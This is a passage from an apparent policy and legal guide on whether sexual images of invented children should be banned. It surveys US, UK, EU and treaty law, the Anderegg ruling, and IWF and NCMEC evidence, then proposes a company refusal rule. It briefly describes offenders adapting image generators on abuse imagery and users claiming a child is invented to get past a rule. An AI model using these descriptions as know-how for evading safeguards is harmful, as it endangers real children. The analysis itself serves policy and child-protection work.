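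The trouble with moralism is deciding whose morality counts. Devlin judged acts by how widely and strongly people condemned them. By that standard he treated gay sex as wrong in 1950s Britain, although he thought the law should tolerate it in private. Later moralists mostly reject his standard, but a drafter who relies on moralism still has to supply a better one.

Many people find moralism convincing in some cases. In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck described a puzzle he called the gamer's dilemma. Most players see nothing wrong with murdering a character in a video game, but they would condemn a game in which the player molests a child, even though neither game has a real victim. Unless there is some relevant difference, players must accept both or condemn both. They might answer that virtual molestation encourages the real crime, but then they need evidence that it does and that virtual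 murder has no similar effect. They might also say that molestation is worse than murder, but few people believe that. Their intuition may reflect something important, but a drafter can't tell what that is from the intuition alone.

Neil Levy had already offered a possible difference in 2002, in an article on virtual child pornography. He thought the case that it harms real children was weak, and objected instead that it eroticises inequality. An adult and a child cannot be sexual equals, so pictures of sex between them present inequality itself as arousing, and Levy thought this helped to keep women subordinate. The argument sounds like moralism, but it is a claim of harm to a group, much like Kernohan's cultural pollution, and needs the same kind of evidence. It also applies to much pornography about adults, and the harm it describes is to women, while most people who condemn these pictures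 are thinking of children.

A drafter who rejects moralism, then, can't ban a picture just for being vile. A ban on sexual images of invented children has to be justified by what the images do to real people, and a ban on clearly labelled images of invented adults fails unless someone can show group harm or a risk to others. Companies have more freedom to refuse. Mill thought we may avoid people whose conduct we dislike without punishing them, and a company may likewise decline to produce images that its staff find repellent. The company should then give that as the reason in its policy and not claim a harm that nobody has shown. But when a few companies supply most of the tools, their refusals start to work like laws, and the case for holding them to the harm principle gets stronger.

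### Don't trust the missing face either way

Weak support for a rule might reflect the identifiable victim effect, which is people's tendency to respond more to a specific victim than to statistical ones. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reported that people responded to a victim who had already been picked out, even when they learned nothing else about the person. In field experiments reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who were taught about the bias gave less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell.

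Later evidence is much weaker. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found an average correlation of 0.05, so identification explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of one poor child. According to the entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's atlas of replications, Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 work and found no effect, with an upper estimate of 0.3 percent of the variation. According to FORRT's summary, *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no difference between one identified victim and one unidentified victim.

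So a drafter shouldn't dismiss critics by saying they would care if the two million cable buyers had faces. The critics may think ten cents is a small loss. The opposite mistake is just as easy with AI images, because a picture of an invented woman in distress gives viewers a face to pity but has no victim behind it. These experiments measured help for people in need, not attitudes to bans, so they can't show that either intuition is right.

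### The sentence a ban must complete

Anyone who proposes to ban some use of fabricated people should be able to complete this sentence:

> Without this ban, [who] would be worse off, because [by what route], by about [how much], as [what evidence] shows.

For the phone cable, the statement might read: "Without this ban, people who buy from sellers with invented reviewers would each pay about ten cents more because of praise that no customer gave, according to a comparison of prices with and without the reviews." A regulator can check every part of that statement and may find that the figure is wrong.

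"Society" is too vague an answer to "who is harmed?" A drafter worried about public consultation should name the people who send in real comments and say what they lose. The amount of harm can be a range, or a small probability of something terrible, as long as the drafter states the probability. A drafter can't name anyone harmed by an AI voice for an audiobook character, since listeners get the story they paid for and know that the character is fictional. For the labelled picture of the invented woman, a drafter can fill in "women" and "because viewers will treat them worse", but the amount and the evidence have to come from research on viewers. Until research supplies them, the drafter should write "unknown" for both, and either consider a less restrictive rule or openly present the objection as a moral one.

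## Find the law on sexual images of children who do not exist

Judges and legislators have argued for decades about who would be worse off if sexual images of invented children were legal. In the United States, where the First Amendment protects free speech, the legality of such an image depends on whether it is obscene and where its owner keeps it. The United Kingdom bans the images in nearly every setting. The usual name for sexual images of children is now child sexual abuse material (CSAM), though American statutes still use the term "child pornography". American judges call the material "virtual" when its maker used no real child.

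### Five Supreme Court cases

American law on this subject rests on five Supreme Court decisions. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) reviews them, then applies them to AI-made images. The full opinion is also available from Law.co as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film, and Georgia convicted the owner of possessing them. The state argued that it could protect his mind from the effects of obscenity. The Court replied that the state should not control what someone reads or watches alone at home. Georgia claimed to be protecting only the viewer, which Mill would also have rejected as a reason for a ban.

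*Miller v. California* (1973) concerned a man who had mailed advertisements for pornographic books to people who hadn't asked for them. The Court used the case to define obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. A work is obscene if it meets three conditions: the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that as a whole it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex; it shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the law specifically defines; and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The harm in *Miller* was to people who received such material unwillingly, to children who might come across it and, more vaguely, to a community whose standards it offended. Prosecutors did not have to show that making it had hurt anyone.

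Harm to the child in the picture became central to the law in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). A shop owner had sold an undercover officer two sexual films of young boys. The Court allowed New York to ban such films even if they were not obscene. It reasoned that making them involves abusing a child, that each copy is a permanent record that hurts the child again as it circulates, and that sales give people a reason to make more. The Court also thought the films had very little value to weigh against these harms.

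*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) let states extend the ban to possession at home. Police had found four sexual photographs of adolescents in Osborne's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The Court rejected that argument because Ohio was trying to protect the children in such photographs, not to control his thoughts. The Court thought that punishing possession would shrink the market. It also mentioned evidence that abusers show the pictures to other children to lure them into sex. An abuser could do that with a picture of an invented child too, so this reason does not obviously depend on whether the child in the picture is real.

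In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the extension, and the Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The law reached images that were not obscene, so *Miller* could not justify it. It also reached images whose makers had abused no child, so *Ferber* and *Osborne* could not justify it either. The government then offered four other ways in which virtual images might harm real children, and the Court rejected each one:

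- Abusers could use the images to seduce children. The Court answered that a government cannot ban speech fit for adults just because it might reach children.
- The images could encourage paedophiles to commit abuse. The Court saw no more than a "remote connection" between the two.
- The images helped to sustain the market for real material. The Court found this implausible, because if buyers thought the two interchangeable, few pornographers would risk prison by abusing a child.
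- The images made it harder to prove that other pictures showed real children. The Court answered that a government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

In its answer about the market, the Court assumed that buyers treat virtual images as a substitute for real ones. That answer fails if many buyers want both. On encouragement, the Court left room for better evidence by asking for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between the images and abuse.

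The decision did not protect every computer-made image. The 1996 law also banned "morphed" pictures, in which someone alters an innocent photograph of a real child to make it sexual. Nobody challenged that ban, and the Court remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children. A generator that puts a real child's face on an invented body raises the same concern.

### The obscenity statute of 2003

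Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. The Act rewrote the child pornography law to cover computer-made images indistinguishable from those of a real minor, but a defendant can escape conviction by proving that nobody used a real child to make them. It also created an obscenity offence, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which applies even if the child does not exist.

Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, quote the Senate committee's reasons for the Act. After the 2002 decision, defendants had begun to claim that any image might be virtual, and prosecutors struggled to prove otherwise. The committee still expected nearly all the material to show real children, because realistic virtual images would remain "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future. Hall and Carpenter point out that almost anyone can now make such images cheaply.

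Section 1466A covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture or painting. The depiction must be obscene and show a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Anyone who produces, distributes or receives such a depiction, or possesses it intending to distribute it, faces five to twenty years in prison for a first offence. Simple possession is a separate offence with a lower penalty. A second version of the ban covers depictions that appear to show a minor in sexual intercourse and lack serious value. A federal judge in Iowa held that version unconstitutional in 2008 because it omits the first two parts of the *Miller* test.

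The offence does not require realism. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the defendant had on his computer three anime images of boys with an adult woman. He argued that the minor had to exist. The court upheld his conviction, citing the clause of § 1466A under which existence "is not a required element". In March 2026 his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to exempt cartoons that nobody could mistake for a picture of a real child. They treated AI-made images as a different problem from his cartoons.

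### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-made sexual images of children. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. According to the government, he had installed and modified the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop and used it to make realistic sexual images of young children. The Independent reported that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-made images, many of them child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

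Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring such material to a minor under 16. When it announced his arrest, the Justice Department said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". The charges were narrower than that statement, because they relied on § 1466A, which requires proof of obscenity. The government later conceded that none of the charged images depicted a real child and that it could not link them to one.

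The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. On 25 August 2026 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously upheld the dismissal. It held that the government could not apply the possession offence to a man for keeping obscene virtual CSAM in his own home, but it did not strike down the offence altogether.

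The government argued that *Stanley* did not cover the defendant because his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet, so he had used interstate commerce and done more than possess the images at home. The court replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The statute requires a link to interstate commerce mainly because Congress needs a constitutional power to legislate, and that requirement has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. The government had also admitted that it would rely only on possession at home to prove this charge.

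Its other argument was that *Stanley* protects only obscenity involving adults. The Supreme Court had used those words in a 2008 decision when summarising the law. The judges thought the summary merely restated the usual distinction between CSAM and obscenity in general. They held that *Stanley* had depended on where the films were rather than what they showed.

The remaining question was whether virtual CSAM does enough harm to override the privacy of the home, as CSAM with real victims did in *Osborne*. The government again cited grooming, the normalising of abuse, the market for real material and the difficulty of proof. It added that § 1466A, unlike the 1996 law, covers only obscene images. The judges thought this distinction made no difference because the Supreme Court had already rejected the same claims about harm.

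The judges accepted that abusers use obscene images to groom children, and that images indistinguishable from photographs may prove more dangerous than the cartoons and video games mentioned in 2002. They admitted to "some misgivings" about following the old decision but considered themselves bound by it. The Supreme Court had allowed for stronger evidence that viewing leads to abuse, but the government offered none and largely repeated the brief it had filed more than twenty years earlier. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

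The production, distribution and transfer charges still stand. *Stanley* did not create a right to sell, import or send obscene material. But a man who generates an obscene image on his laptop starts possessing it the moment he makes it. In the Seventh Circuit he now has a right to keep the image, although making it is still a crime under the statute. Anderegg had claimed a right both to make and to keep such images, according to The Independent, but this appeal concerned only possession. If a later court holds that he had no right to make them, the right to keep them will be of little use, because receiving them from someone else is also a crime.

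### A conviction in Ohio

Six months before the Seventh Circuit ruled, a federal court in Ohio had reached the opposite view on possession. The judge denied Cody Prater's First Amendment challenge to his indictment, ruling that the Constitution does not protect the receipt or possession of obscene AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* (2026) reports that a jury then convicted Prater in early February on four counts: receiving and possessing CSAM of real children, and receiving and possessing obscene AI-made images, which he had generated from text prompts. Prater, who already had a record as a sex offender, faced 15 to 40 years in prison on some of the charges.

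His case is a weaker test of the law than Anderegg's because he also had videos of real babies and toddlers being abused. Under *Osborne*, a government can punish possession of those videos wherever he kept them, so he would face a long sentence even if an appeal removed the AI counts. But the two rulings on possessing AI images are hard to reconcile. The Seventh Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in Ohio, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. Until a higher court settles the matter, possessing the same image may be constitutionally protected in Wisconsin but lead to prison in Ohio.

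Prosecutors must prove obscenity only when no real child is involved. The law made this distinction even before *Anderegg*, so an investigator quoted in the Justice Department release was wrong to say the verdict showed that there is "no distinction under the law" between real and AI-generated material.

### Could the Supreme Court change its mind?

Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* asked the Supreme Court for further guidance. In a concurrence, which Law.co prints after the main opinion, Lee recalled Justice Clarence Thomas's 2002 warning that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child. Thomas thought the government might then have a compelling reason to restrict "some narrow category" of lawful images so that it could enforce the law against real abuse. Lee noted that, according to some experts, that day may have come. He cited testimony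 that reports of AI-made images are a growing burden on investigators, and a warning that offenders may alter pictures of real abuse to look computer-made.

von Spakovsky and Peluso (2026), in *Clarence Thomas offers a path to ban realistic AI child abuse images*, favour this approach. It has the advantage of being narrow, because investigators do not waste time looking for the child in a cartoon. But it needs evidence. Thomas himself pointed out in 2002 that the government had not cited a single defendant who had won an acquittal by claiming that an image was computer-generated. A legislature that wants to use his argument should look for such acquittals now, or for prosecutions that collapsed before trial.

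The concurrence also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. If people who make virtual CSAM want real images to train their models on, demand for virtual CSAM may increase demand for real CSAM. The Supreme Court's 2002 reasoning about the market would then no longer hold, and the case would look more like *Osborne*. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the child-protection group PACT, similarly objects that the images do not arise "in a vacuum", since generators learn from existing pictures.

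This argument is more promising because it involves harm to real children, but it requires proof about a particular generator or what its users do. PACT's point that generators learn from existing images is true of every picture they produce, including landscapes. A developer who had kept all abuse images out of the training data could fairly reply that the argument did not apply to its model. The judges considered the record in Anderegg's case insufficient to settle the matter.

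Other commentators want the Supreme Court to revisit its earlier decisions. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the Court should at least reconsider its 2002 reasoning, because it could not have imagined AI-made CSAM at its present scale. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Court to clarify obscenity law as well as the law on child pornography. The government had until 23 November 2026, 90 days after the *Anderegg* ruling, to ask the Supreme Court to review it, unless it sought a rehearing or obtained more time. Anyone who plans to rely on the ruling should check the docket first.

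### The United Kingdom

British prosecutors don't have to show that a real child exists. In England and Wales, it is a crime under the Protection of Children Act 1978 to make or distribute an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, and a 1988 Act makes it a crime to possess one. Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar laws. A pseudo-photograph is any image that looks like a photograph, whether made with computer graphics or by other means. An invented person has no real age, so the test under the 1978 Act is how old the person looks. If the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats them as one, even if some of their physical features are those of an adult.

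Drawings and cartoons fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must either focus on the child's genitals or anal region or show a sexual act listed in the Act. The Act expressly includes imaginary children. Someone charged under it in Anderegg's position could not defend himself by saying that the children were invented or that he had kept the pictures at home.

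The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the government's reasons: AI-made CSAM often uses the likeness of real children, offenders use it to groom and blackmail children, the images normalise abuse, and their volume could make real victims harder to identify. Most of these reasons are close to those the US Supreme Court rejected in 2002. Parliament can act on them because British courts cannot strike down an Act and the European Convention on Human Rights allows proportionate limits on free expression to prevent crime and protect other people. This gives Parliament more freedom than Congress has, but it does not make the reasons better supported.

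Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, a service or any information in electronic form, so the definition is wide enough to cover an add-on to a generator. The maximum sentence is five years. Directors and managers who consent to the offence or connive at it are guilty along with their company. The offence covers tools for making photographs and pseudo-photographs and, outside Scotland, tools for making prohibited images.

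According to the factsheet, offenders already train ordinary models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. It was already illegal to make, share or possess the images, but not the models. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". That seems right for a general-purpose generator, because its developer did not make it to produce abuse imagery, even if some customers misuse it. The Act does not explain how to treat a model made for several uses, one of which is illegal. People who possess or supply a tool have a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. An online service that unknowingly stores such a tool for a user is not liable if it removes the tool promptly once it finds out. Investigators, the security services and the communications regulator Ofcom have defences of their own, and ministers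 may authorise others to test models.

These sections did not take effect when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law. In late August 2026 the Act's official text still marked all three, for England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland, as "prospective". Prosecutors cannot use them until they come into force. The existing bans on the images do not depend on the new sections.

### Treaties and the European Union

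International agreements mostly let each country decide whether to ban sexual images of children who do not exist. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires its parties to criminalise several acts involving child pornography, which it defines to include "realistic images representing a minor". But a country may opt out of that part of the definition and of criminalising possession. When the United States joined, it agreed to cover realistic images only as far as its Constitution and federal law allow, and gave distributing obscene material as an example of a crime under federal law.

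The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, gives countries a similar choice. Article 14 covers producing, sharing and possessing material that depicts or represents a person under 18 in sexual activity. A country may limit the offence to material that represents "an existing person", and can then comply fully even if its law does not cover material showing wholly invented children. The convention takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it.

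The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse goes further than either treaty. It requires member states to criminalise realistic images of a child in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the child exists. The one exception is optional. A member state may choose not to punish someone who makes a realistic image and keeps it solely for private use, provided that he used no pornographic material showing a real child, or a person who appears to be one, to produce it, and that there is no risk of the image spreading. A country could therefore exempt the man with the laptop from the production offence as well as the possession offence, which the Seventh Circuit did not do in *Anderegg*. But he would find it hard to use the exception if his generator had been trained on abuse images, and Anderegg would have lost it by sending images to a minor.

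In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a directive to replace the 2011 one, with wording intended to ensure that it covers AI-made images. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to add an offence for AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse, similar to the British offence. A new directive would bind individuals only once member states had written it into their criminal law, so national laws based on the 2011 directive are still the ones to check.

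The AI Act's ban on systems that produce CSAM, in force since 2 December 2026, also covers invented children, but regulators enforce it mainly through fines on companies. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users, so dealing with someone who makes such images privately is left to national criminal law.

For a sexual image of a child who does not exist, the main rules compare as follows.

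| Jurisdiction and image | Making | Sharing | Possessing | Must a real child exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal), obscene | Crime | Crime | Crime by statute, but protected at home in the Seventh Circuit | No |
| United States (federal), not obscene | Protected | Protected | Protected | Yes, for a ban to apply |
| United Kingdom, looks like a photograph | Crime if indecent | Crime if indecent | Crime if indecent | No |
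| England, Wales and Northern Ireland, drawing or cartoon | No separate offence, but the maker usually possesses it | General obscenity law may apply | Crime if a "prohibited image" | No |
| European Union, 2011 directive, realistic | Crime, with an optional exception for private use | Crime | Crime, with the same optional exception | No |
| Budapest Convention, realistic | Crime if meant for distribution online, unless the country opts out | Crime, unless the country opts out | Crime, unless the country opts out | Each country chooses |
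| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Crime, unless the country limits the offence to existing persons | Same | Same | Each country chooses |

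## Weigh the evidence on those images and set the rule

The government lost its appeal in *Anderegg* partly because it offered no new evidence that sexual images of invented children harm real ones. Researchers and charities have since gathered a lot of evidence on AI-made CSAM, but most of it concerns pictures of real children. A drafter has to work out how much of it applies to images of invented children.

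### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts search for CSAM online and have it removed. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the analysts found 8,029 AI-made images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that they found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026.

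Pandey gives 4,512 images for 2025, but the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586, which is the number that adds up to 8,029 with the videos. The difference hardly matters, because there were 40 percent more images in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025 using the lower figure, and 38 percent more using the higher one.

Over a longer period, the totals are less steady than those percentages suggest. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* puts the 2024 total at 7,063 realistic images and videos, nearly all of them still images. Still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. One possible reason is that a single web page can hold a large collection, so a few collections can shift the annual total. In 2024 the analysts found 7,644 AI images, including cartoon-like ones, in only 245 reports.

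A hotline count shows what analysts found and recognised. It is good evidence that realistic AI videos went from rare to common within a year. It can't show how many images exist, because analysts don't see what people keep on their own computers or send in encrypted messages. They also record an image as AI-made only when its source or metadata shows it, so they probably count some convincing fakes as photographs. The count also doesn't show how many children are involved, since one child can appear in hundreds of pictures. The AI images that analysts recognised made up 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images they recorded in 2025.

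### How many of the images show no real child?

A drafter most needs to know what share of the images show nobody real, but the IWF's counts don't include that figure, and it would be hard to estimate. The IWF says its experts can often tell that a picture is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the event never happened. They have no such clue when the child is invented, so any share calculated from the images they identify as synthetic would probably understate how many show nobody real.

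The nearest substitute comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM from technology companies in the United States. In *The Work Never Stops* (2026), NCMEC counts more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI. Amazon sent 1.1 million of them, without enough detail for anyone to act on. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for known abuse images, and that by its own account none of its reports concerned AI-made material. At least 78 percent of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 therefore involved no AI-made images, although the press had described them as a flood of such images. Amazon had also set its scanner to over-report, so many of the files were not abuse images.

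The remaining reports are more useful. More than 145,000 concerned people using AI on an existing abuse file, more than 30,000 concerned people who uploaded a file and tried to turn it into CSAM, and more than 7,000 concerned people making or possessing AI-made CSAM. Using those minimum figures, the share of reports that began with an existing file is

(145,000 + 30,000) / 182,000 ≈ 96 percent.

Most of the misuse that companies report therefore seems to start from a picture, usually of a real person. The share of all AI-made CSAM that shows invented children is unknown, and a drafter should say so rather than cite the 4 percent figure. Companies catch known abuse files by matching them against a database, which misses new pictures of invented children. People who run a generator on their own computer mostly don't appear in these reports, and another 133,000 reports did not explain how AI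 was involved.

### Five ways the images might reach real children

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) make the fullest case against the images, in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. They acknowledge that they rely largely on reports from industry, charities and the press. The evidence is much better for some of their claims than for others.

The evidence is strongest on the use of real victims' pictures to build generators. Researchers found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned images, and the training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion included some of this material. Offenders also adapt generators on purpose. IWF analysts found 202 adapted models on one dark web forum in December 2025, and some of them reproduce the likeness of known victims. The IWF has documented models trained on pictures of a victim it calls Olivia. Someone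 she trusted abused her from age three to eight, and she is now in her twenties.

The ordinary likeness rules protect Olivia from new pictures of her because she is an identifiable person, so objecting to those pictures doesn't require a theory of diffuse harm. If the child in the picture is invented, it is the training that wrongs Olivia, so this evidence is a better reason to clean up training data than to ban every picture.

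The evidence that investigators lose time to these images is expert judgement. Police who can't tell a photograph from a fake may search for a child who does not exist while a real one waits for help. This is plausible, but neither the IWF nor Ó Ciardha and colleagues measure the hours lost or the rescues delayed. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* does show how little companies help investigators. Between 2023 and 2025 its staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-made, while the companies that sent in reports had flagged just over 11,000. Defendants may also claim that genuine evidence of abuse is fake, though the IWF describes such arguments as limited so far.

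Blackmail is well documented, but its victims are real and identifiable. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-made CSAM, cites a survey of young Australians in which 41 percent of sexual extortion victims said the blackmailer's material had been digitally manipulated. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. A blackmailer needs a picture of the person he is threatening, so a picture of an invented child is no use to him.

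An AI-made image may help an abuser groom a child, because he can show it to her to make abuse seem normal. The evidence is case reports, including the allegation that Anderegg sent AI-made images to a minor. Those cases establish that this happens, but not how often, or whether an abuser without AI images would have used something else.

The claim that the images make abuse seem normal to viewers rests on theory and expert judgement. People who look at CSAM often tell themselves that it hurts nobody, and "no child was involved" is an easy excuse. But Ó Ciardha and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of a direct link between such beliefs and the risk of offending. They also cite a British survey in which 40 percent of adults thought AI-made CSAM was legal or weren't sure, but this shows confusion about the law rather than tolerance of abuse.

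Escalation, the claim that viewers go on to abuse children, has attracted the most research, nearly all of it on people who viewed real abuse. In 2021 a Finnish charity, Protect Children, surveyed 5,171 people about their use of CSAM. According to the IWF, 44 percent said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37 percent said they had sought contact afterwards. A 2022 study by Insoll and colleagues found that people who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact. But a man who already wants to abuse children will probably both view more and seek more contact, and a survey can't easily separate his existing desires from the effect of the images.

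Babchishin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Order of Sexual Offending Is Risk-Relevant*, looked at which offence came first. They studied 85 men who had each committed two distinct sexual offences:

- 40 committed an image offence and then another image offence.
- 35 committed a contact offence and then an image offence.
- 10 committed an image offence and then a contact offence.

A fifth of the 50 who started with images went on to a contact offence. The sample left out everyone who offended only once, so that fraction isn't the risk for viewers in general.

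Counts of known offences also miss many contact offences. *Legal revision of "child pornography" (§184b German Criminal Code)* describes a meta-analysis of 21 studies covering 4,464 online sexual offenders, of whom one in eight had a known contact offence. In the studies that also asked the offenders, the figure was 55 percent. The two kinds of offending therefore overlap heavily, but some of the men had probably abused a child before they viewed any images. The paper says that research has neither established nor ruled out a direct effect of viewing on contact offences.

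There is even less research on people who view only synthetic images. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, a study of newspaper reports, describes a man with more than 30,000 images, all cartoons or computer-generated, who said he could see himself committing worse offences as a result. He may have been right about himself, but his case is weak evidence about other viewers. In *Crossing the Line*, de Roos and Willkomm (2026) asked 228 men from the general population how their use of pornography had changed. Relative to how much they watched, the men had escalated most in extreme and niche categories. The men were surveyed only once, so the study can't show that any kind of picture caused the change.

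### Could the images prevent abuse?

Synthetic images could instead replace real abuse. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri argued in 2018 that sexual material made without a real child may not be harmful in itself and could give some people who are attracted to children an outlet that keeps them from offending. If they are right, a ban could expose some children to the abuse it is meant to prevent.

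The main evidence for this comes from studies of whole populations. Diamond and colleagues (2011) found that reported child sexual abuse in the Czech Republic fell after 1989, when pornography, including child pornography, became widely available. But communism also collapsed there in 1989, and policing, reporting and family life all changed at about the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of pornography.

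Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the comparison with programmes that give addicts a measured dose of a drug under supervision. A generator supplies unlimited material in private, as extreme as the user likes, and nobody checks how he is doing. They also cite an IWF report that some offenders share AI images intending them as a gateway to real CSAM. The IWF's analysts often find AI images and real CSAM posted side by side. Some users evidently want both, contrary to what the Supreme Court assumed in 2002. However, people who post in these forums may differ from those who never do.

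Suppose 1,000 men use the images. If the images stop ten of them from abusing a child and lead five others to abuse one, the images protect children overall. If those numbers are reversed, the images endanger children overall. No study has measured either number for AI-made images. The IWF is right that nobody has shown a protective effect, but nobody has directly shown an increase in contact offences either.

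With so little known, much depends on who has to prove their case. Ó Ciardha and colleagues call it an "extraordinary" claim that the images are harmless, and want extraordinary evidence for it. That standard seems wrong for deciding whether to send someone to prison, because the state should have to prove the harm, but it is reasonable for deciding whether a company should start supplying the images to anyone with an account. Even if the substitution argument turned out to be correct for some patients, it would support only a supervised clinical trial. Ó Ciardha and colleagues leave room for such research, using tightly controlled material that neither depicts real children nor derives from pictures of them.

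### The rule

A rule for an AI company can rest on the better evidence and leave escalation open. The sentence that every ban should complete would read:

Without this ban, some real children would be worse off. Users could obtain sexual images of them by claiming the children were invented, and abusers could obtain images to use in grooming. Documented cases of both kinds of image support this, though the amount of harm is unknown.

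The first reason carries most of the weight. A model can't tell an invented eight-year-old from a description of the girl next door. The IWF's analysts can sometimes tell because they know the victims' faces, but a company has no such knowledge and should not want a database of abused children to check against. If the rule applied only to real children, a user could get round it by saying that the child was made up. The rule should therefore be:

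> Never make a sexual image of anyone who appears to be a child, or whom the request presents as a child, whether or not the child exists.

A company may adopt this rule where the American government may not. The First Amendment limits what the state can punish, as in *Ashcroft* and *Anderegg*, but it does not require a company to make any image. A refusal is also much less severe than a prison sentence, so less evidence is enough to justify it. And the company would be making the image itself, which can be a crime in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

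Even if every large company adopts the rule, it blocks very little that anyone has a good reason to want. Researchers have not established that viewing these images causes abuse, so the policy should not give that as a reason. It can accurately give two others: we can't tell which children are real, and abusers use such images.

The rule is more likely to stop casual users, including teenagers who want to humiliate a classmate, than committed offenders. According to the IWF, committed offenders favour models they can run on their own computers, and some of their forums ban company-run services for fear that these could identify members. Companies that find CSAM should also tell NCMEC exactly how AI was involved, so that nobody again mistakes a scan of training data for a surge in new images.

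### The hard cases

The case for the ban is weakest for drawings. A cartoon doesn't waste a detective's time, and it is less likely to show a recognisable child. But an abuser can still use a drawing for grooming, and it can be a likeness of a real child. Some such drawings are also illegal in England and the United States. A company should therefore ban sexual drawings of children too, but admit that it does so partly for legal reasons and partly because its staff find them repellent. A character who looks ten is a child under the rule, even if she is a 500-year-old vampire in the story. The rule doesn't cover a picture-book drawing of a toddler in the bath, because it isn't sexual.

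Written fiction needs a different rule. Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* and Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye* both depict the sexual abuse of a girl, and treating them as CSAM would be absurd. A model should help a novelist write about abuse, including the abuser's self-deception and what happens to the child afterwards. It can do that without describing the child in a way meant to arouse, and it should decline to write such descriptions. The same limit applies to role-play, where the user takes part in the scene. The IWF has found chatbots on the ordinary web that invite users to act out the abuse of a child, and labelling this fiction doesn't exempt it from the limit. There is less evidence on text than on images, so a company should keep this part of the rule narrow.

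The rule should allow survivors' accounts. A woman may want help with a statement to the police, a letter to her family or a memoir, and the statement may have to record exactly what someone did to her. A model that refuses because her account mentions a child and a sexual act hurts a real person to protect an invented one. It should help her state the facts plainly, without adding sexual detail. It should not make a picture of the abuse, even at her request, because it can't confirm who is asking and she could not control where the picture went.

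Educational uses are mostly straightforward. Parents need words to explain puberty and unwanted touching, teachers need lessons on sextortion, and doctors and social workers need to know the signs of abuse. All of this is text, and none of it is sexual in the relevant sense. For anatomy, people can learn as much from a labelled diagram as from a realistic nude picture of a child, and the diagram carries far less risk, so a general-purpose generator should produce only diagrams.

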